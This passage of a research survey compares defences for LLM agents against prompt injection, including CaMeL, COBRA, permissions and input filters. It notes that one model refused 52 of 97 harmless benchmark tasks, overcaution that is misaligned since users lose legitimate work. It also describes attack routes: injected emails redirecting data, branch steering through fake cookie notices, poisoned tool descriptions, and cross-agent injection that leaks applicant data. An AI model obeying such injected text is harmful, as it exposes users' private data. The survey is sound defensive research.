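1. The user asks for the key points of their unread email. The planner writes a program that fetches the messages, has the reader summarise them, and shows the summary to the user.
2. The interpreter fetches the messages, including the attacker's, and labels them as untrusted.
3. The reader writes the summary. The injection may fool it completely, but the reader can't send email, so the worst it can do is return a bad summary.
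4. The interpreter shows the summary to the user and stops. No line of the program sends anything, so the tax documents stay where they are.

A fake chain of thought would fare no better here than a crude command, because the planner never reads either one.

Willison's original proposal would also have stopped this attack, but it had a gap when the user did want to send something. Suppose the user says, "Send my tax documents to my accountant, whose address is in their last email." The program now includes a line that sends the documents to whatever address the reader returns. An injection in that email could make the reader return the attacker's address, and the program would then send the documents to the attacker even though its plan was correct.

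CaMeL closes this gap with labels, which its designers call capabilities. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes them as a record, attached to each value, of where it came from and who may read it. An address extracted from an email therefore counts as untrusted too. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that allows or denies the call after checking it and its labels. A policy for sending email might allow only recipients the user already trusts. The interpreter would then block the attacker's address or ask the user about it. It would also ask about the accountant's real address if that was new.

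### What the protection costs

Narisetty and colleagues summarise CaMeL's original results on AgentDojo. With OpenAI's o3 model, CaMeL completed 77% of tasks under attack, compared with 84% for the undefended agent, and used about 2.8 times as many tokens. No injection covered by CaMeL's threat model succeeded.

Other researchers also found CaMeL very secure, but they often measured a larger loss of utility. In *SecureClaw* (2026), a study of a competing defence, none of 629 attacks on CaMeL succeeded, but it completed only 29 of 97 tasks without an attack. The researchers had to adapt CaMeL's code to their test, which may explain some of the loss. In *AutoDojo*, CaMeL was the most effective of ten defences overall, but it also caused the largest loss of utility without attacks on four of the five models.

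CaMeL may reduce task completion less as models improve. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested it with five models on AssetOpsBench, a set of professional tasks that several agents share. CaMeL lowered the share of completed tasks by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Fable 5. These tests used no data policies, which would probably have lowered completion further. The researchers also had to document the format of every tool's output, because the planner writes code to process results that it never receives.

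### False content in an approved plan

CaMeL controls which actions the agent takes, but it can't verify that the text returned by the model that reads untrusted data is true. An injection could still make a summary leave out a warning from the user's bank.

False content does more damage when the plan depends on what the agent sees. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) adapted CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen. The planner has to prepare for many possible screens, so its plans averaged about 40 branches, compared with fewer than four on AgentDojo. In one branch, the agent might close any cookie notice that appears. An attacker can buy an advertisement that looks like a cookie notice, and the agent's click then opens the attacker's site. The advertisement contains no instruction, and the agent never leaves its plan. Foerster and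 colleagues call this attack branch steering.

Zingrillo, Foerster and colleagues (2026) found in *Securing Computer-Use Agents Against Branch Steering Attacks* that branch steering succeeded in 65 of 74 tests (87.8%) against the adapted CaMeL, almost as often as against an ordinary agent (90.5%). They then built COBRA, whose planner attaches limits to each branch before the agent sees any page. These limits can specify which sites the agent may contact and what it may enter in a form. Separate software checks every outgoing web request and tool call against these limits.

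COBRA reduced the attack success rate to 0% and kept 97% benign utility. Zingrillo and colleagues designed the tests around COBRA's own protections, so this result probably overstates its effectiveness, but it also blocked 1,289 of 1,312 attacks from four other benchmarks. COBRA can't check whether what the screen shows is true. If the user's permission depends on a fact that only an untrusted page can supply, the planner is supposed to ask the user before starting.

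### Tasks that cannot be planned in advance

Some requests contain almost no information that the planner can use. If the user says, "Do everything on my to-do list", the plan depends on a list that the planner isn't allowed to read.

*AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that earlier tests hid this problem, since only 6 of AgentDojo's 97 tasks require the agent to change its plan along the way. All 60 of AgentDyn's tasks require this, and each includes a helpful third-party instruction, such as a request on a checkout page to log in first. The table shows some of the results against a static attack.

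| Model | Defence | Benign utility | ASR |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | None | 53.3% | 37.8% |
| GPT-4o | CaMeL | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-4o | DRIFT | 30.0% | 0.8% |
| GPT-4o | PIGuard | 10.0% | 1.7% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | None | 10.0% | 11.9% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | Meta-SecAlign training | 55.0% | 9.0% |

CaMeL completed no tasks on any of the four models tested, so its attack success rate of 0% means little. DRIFT, which also starts from a plan but can revise it, kept more than half of GPT-4o's utility.

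This is the best evidence that architectural limits can make an agent useless, but it comes from tasks chosen to be hard for fixed plans. Nobody has measured what share of real requests resemble these tasks. The agents were also told not to ask the user for confirmation, which removed one way for a restricted agent to continue safely. The trained model's 9.0% is optimistic, because adaptive attacks have broken Meta-SecAlign on nearly every task.

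### Who writes the policies, and what do they trust?

Someone has to write CaMeL's policies and keep them up to date. Its designers list this among its main limitations, and Willison doubts that ordinary users could do it well. Policies also check one tool call at a time. Nikolaou and colleagues point out that such policies can't easily express a rule about a whole task, such as "resolve or escalate every security incident before finishing". CaMeLoT checks the plan against such rules before the plan runs.

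Writing a policy also takes foresight. The writer has to know which actions are dangerous and which sources deserve trust, but doesn't have to predict how an attacker will phrase an injection.

A design can fail entirely if it trusts the wrong input. CaMeL's planner reads tool descriptions, so a poisoned description reaches the one model that untrusted text should never reach. The planner also trusts the user's message, even if a company's "Summarize with AI" button wrote part of it. Narisetty and colleagues describe a similar case in which a user pastes in untrusted text. COBRA detects a tool description that changes after the user approves it, but not one that was malicious from the start.

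Peters-Gill and colleagues found another such route where agents work together. In their example, one agent fetched information about job applicants from a database, a coordinating agent summarised it, and a third was supposed to send the summary to a colleague. Each agent ran CaMeL, but the third treated the coordinator's message as its user's request. An injection hidden in the database therefore reached the third agent as a trusted instruction, and it emailed the applicants' details to an outsider.

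The proposed fix sends instructions and data between agents through separate channels, and the receiving planner sees only the instructions. In tests on a multi-agent version of AgentDojo, with 949 attacks on each of five models, the average attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% with CaMeL on each agent, and 0% with the separate channels. On AssetOpsBench, the separate channels lowered utility by a further 3.2 percentage points.

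An architectural defence can therefore miss an attack its designers didn't anticipate, just as training can. But the repair is more durable, because rewording the attack doesn't help once untrusted data can't enter the instruction channel.

### Permissions, logged-out browsing, confirmation and filters

Most developers use simpler protections than CaMeL. They differ in whether anyone has to recognise the attack.

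| Protection | Who must recognise the attack? | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Restricted permissions | Nobody | The attacker misuses an action that is still allowed |
| Logged-out browsing | Nobody | Many tasks need the user's account |
| User confirmation | The user | The user approves without looking closely |
| Input filter | The filter | The attack looks like ordinary text |

**Restricted permissions** suit the email example. An agent that only has to summarise an inbox doesn't need to send anything, so the developer can remove its ability to send. Progent is a more flexible system that checks every tool call against a set of rules. Narisetty and colleagues found that it lowered ASR on a small model from 25.8% to 4.2%. An attack designed to get around it reached only 2.6%, but they tried just one such attack, written by hand. Progent kept ASR at or below 11% against the adaptive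 attacks in *AutoDojo*, even on tasks where the user let a document decide what to do, and lowered benign utility by at most seven points. Its rules worked less well with the larger sets of tools in AgentDyn, where GPT-4o completed only 6.7% of tasks.

Permissions can also fail in practice. Poireault (2026), in *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*, reports on a talk by Ariel Fogel of Pillar Security. Fogel described attacks that were easier because the commands the attacker needed were already on a list of approved commands. In other cases, the agent's output had changed the boundaries of its own sandbox.

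Fogel also discussed Meta's rule of thumb that, without human approval, an agent should have no more than two of three things: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate with outsiders. The email agent has all three. Fogel considers the rule helpful but incomplete, since some attacks have worked when an agent had only two.

**Logged-out browsing** removes the agent's access to the user's accounts. OpenAI recommends it for Atlas whenever a task doesn't require an account. A malicious page can still mislead the agent, but it can't make the agent open the user's email. Logged-out browsing doesn't help with tasks that need an account, such as summarising an inbox.

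**User confirmation** leaves the decision to a person. Atlas is supposed to ask before it completes a purchase or sends an email. This protects the user only if they notice that something is wrong, and people who see many requests tend to approve them automatically. The dialog also has to show the right details, which Cursor's did not when a poisoned tool stole login keys.

ChatGPT has a more selective check called Safe Url, which looks for information from the conversation that is about to go to a third party. It either shows the user that information and asks for approval, or blocks the transfer. OpenAI designed it for cases in which an injection has already fooled the model. The check can work without recognising the injection, as long as it detects the data leaving.

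**Input filters**, like a trained agent, are trained on examples of attacks and can miss new ones. Adaptive attacks got past several of them by imitating ordinary documents. OpenAI reports that filters usually miss well-developed attacks, and compares the task to spotting a lie without knowing the context. One attack that outside researchers reported in 2025 looked like a routine email about a company restructuring, and it worked on ChatGPT half the time. With the ProtectAI filter, which wrongly flagged helpful instructions as attacks, GPT-4o completed none of the AgentDyn tasks.

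### Training or architecture?

OpenAI says prompt injection is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'", much like scams aimed at people, and combines training with other safeguards. It says that the trained model refuses most attempts to steal data from ChatGPT conversations and that Safe Url handles the rest. OpenAI gives no figures for either, so outsiders can't tell how much each contributes.

Willison trusts training far less. He argues that blocking 99% of attacks "is a failing grade" in security, because attackers will look for the 1% that works. He called CaMeL the first credible defence because it doesn't rely on adding more AI. Schneier on Security's *Applying Security Engineering to Prompt Injection Security* (2025) also described CaMeL as an apparently important advance.

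Whether 99% is good enough depends on what the agent can do. A 1% failure rate may be acceptable if the worst result is a misleading restaurant recommendation, but not if the agent can empty a bank account. Willison's argument is therefore strongest for agents with broad powers, but those agents also lose the most usefulness under strict limits.

Some supporters of architectural limits openly accept that loss. Willison (2025), in *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, quotes a paper by 11 researchers from organisations including IBM, Google and Microsoft. Their designs deliberately prevent agents from solving arbitrary tasks, which they consider a worthwhile trade. Li and colleagues disagree, and after seeing how many tasks the restricted agents failed, they suggested that training could be the more practical defence.

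In the best recent result for training, Chen and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B with SecPO and attacked it with the adaptive search from *The Attacker Moves Second*. With 800 attempts per task, the search succeeded on 8.8% of AgentDojo tasks, compared with 78.8% for a model trained with the Meta-SecAlign method. Utility did not drop noticeably on nine benchmarks. This large improvement required no restriction on the agent's actions, but a persistent attacker would still succeed on about one task in 11.

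Narisetty and colleagues warn that researchers have tested architectural limits mostly with static attacks. Many trained models and filters also looked secure against static attacks until someone tried adaptive ones. CaMeL's planner never reads the attack, so the case for its protection of the plan doesn't rest on these tests alone, but its policies and code still need adaptive testing.

### Using both

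The two approaches cover different failures, so a developer has good reason to combine them. CaMeL can stop the email agent from forwarding documents however the attacker words the injection. Training could make the agent's reader less likely to write a false summary, which CaMeL can't prevent.

Peters-Gill and colleagues came closest to testing the combination when they ran recent commercial models with and without CaMeL. With CaMeL, the attack success rate fell from 1.5% to 0% for Claude Fable 5 and from 36.1% to 0.5% for the older GPT-4.1. GPT-5.5's rate was 0% either way. The newer models' resistance is probably due in part to their training, but the static attacks were too weak to show how much CaMeL added. Fable 5 also refused 52 of 97 harmless tasks, perhaps because it recognised the benchmark, so its utility is hard to judge.

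A better experiment would test the same model inside CaMeL before and after adversarial training. The attacker would adapt its injections to make the reader return false information, and the researchers would measure how often the user received a wrong answer and how often the agent took a harmful action.
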